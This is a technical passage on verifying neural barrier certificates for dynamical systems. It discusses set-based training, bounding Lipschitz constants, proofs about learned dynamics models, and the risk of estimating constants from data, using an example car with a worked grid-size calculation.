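Engineers can also make the proof part of the training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training loss over whole sets of states instead of single samples. If the loss reaches zero, the barrier is valid, so training stops and no separate check is needed. The paper compares this method with three existing tools on systems with up to eight state variables, using ten random initialisations for each experiment. One of those tools, FOSSIL, succeeded in 70% of runs on a system with six variables and 80% on one with eight.

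Training can also limit the barrier's Lipschitz constant, so that a covering proof needs fewer points. Robey and colleagues include such limits in their ideal training problem but find them hard to enforce directly. They suggest training without the limits, then calculating the constants, and adjusting the margins and retraining if the conditions fail.

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid upper bound for common networks, but the bound is usually much too large. If it were 27 for a function whose true constant is 5, the grid for the example car would grow from 16 million points to about 2.6 billion. Robey and colleagues cite a tighter method based on semidefinite programming. The barrier condition also involves the gradient of h, for which they knew of no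 general method except sampling. The gradient bounds of Vertovec and colleagues now partly fill this gap.

### Proofs about a learned model

The verification methods above start from equations of motion, which a purely offline learner does not have. The learner can instead train a neural network to predict the motion, and Vertovec and colleagues note that their bounds also work for such networks. The resulting proof is about the network, and it applies to the vehicle only if the network's error has a known bound.

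For the version of the example car with lagging steering, the random recordings contain no tyre slip. A verifier could correctly prove that a full turn avoids the obstacle in a model trained on these recordings, but the real car would slip and might crash.

A safety margin for model error solves this if the error bound holds at every state and control. Proving such a bound from samples again requires the samples to cover the space, now with the steering rate as a fourth variable. At a spacing of 0.01, this raises the number of grid points from 16 million to about 5 billion. Fewer samples are needed if the dynamics are control-affine, because two clearly different steering rates near each state are then enough.

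Knowing the form of the equations helps much more, because engineers can then use the verifier to prove the condition over a range of values for each unknown parameter.

### Lipschitz constants estimated from data

When the equations are unknown, the Lipschitz constant cannot be derived from them. Salamati and colleagues estimated it from samples in all three of their case studies. They calculated the slope between pairs of sampled states, recorded the steepest slope in each of many batches, and fitted these maxima with a probability distribution that has an upper limit. They used the fitted limit as the Lipschitz constant. Rickard and colleagues estimated their constants with a method from the same source.

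Such an estimate may be accurate for a system that behaves similarly everywhere, but it cannot support an unconditional proof. The two cars that differ only in a small gap produce the same samples, so they produce the same slopes and the same estimate, which is far too low for the second car. The stated confidence levels do not account for this risk because the theorems treat the constant as known.

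In the lane-keeping study, the estimated constant was 10. Based on the published figures, the proof would have failed with any constant above about 10.3, so underestimating the constant by 3% would be enough to invalidate the proof.

Deriving the Lipschitz constant from physical limits is safer. For systems with additive noise and quadratic barriers, Salamati and colleagues derive it from bounds on the system's motion and on how strongly that motion responds to changes in the state. The formula also depends on the size of the barrier's coefficients, which are unknown until the program is solved. Salamati and colleagues therefore limit the coefficients in advance and raise the limit step by step until a solution exists.

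For the example car, the constant for the motion follows from the speed alone. If the car always drives at 0.6 units per second, its velocity can change by at most 0.6 units per second for each radian of heading. This limit also holds between recorded states, as long as the speed is constant there.
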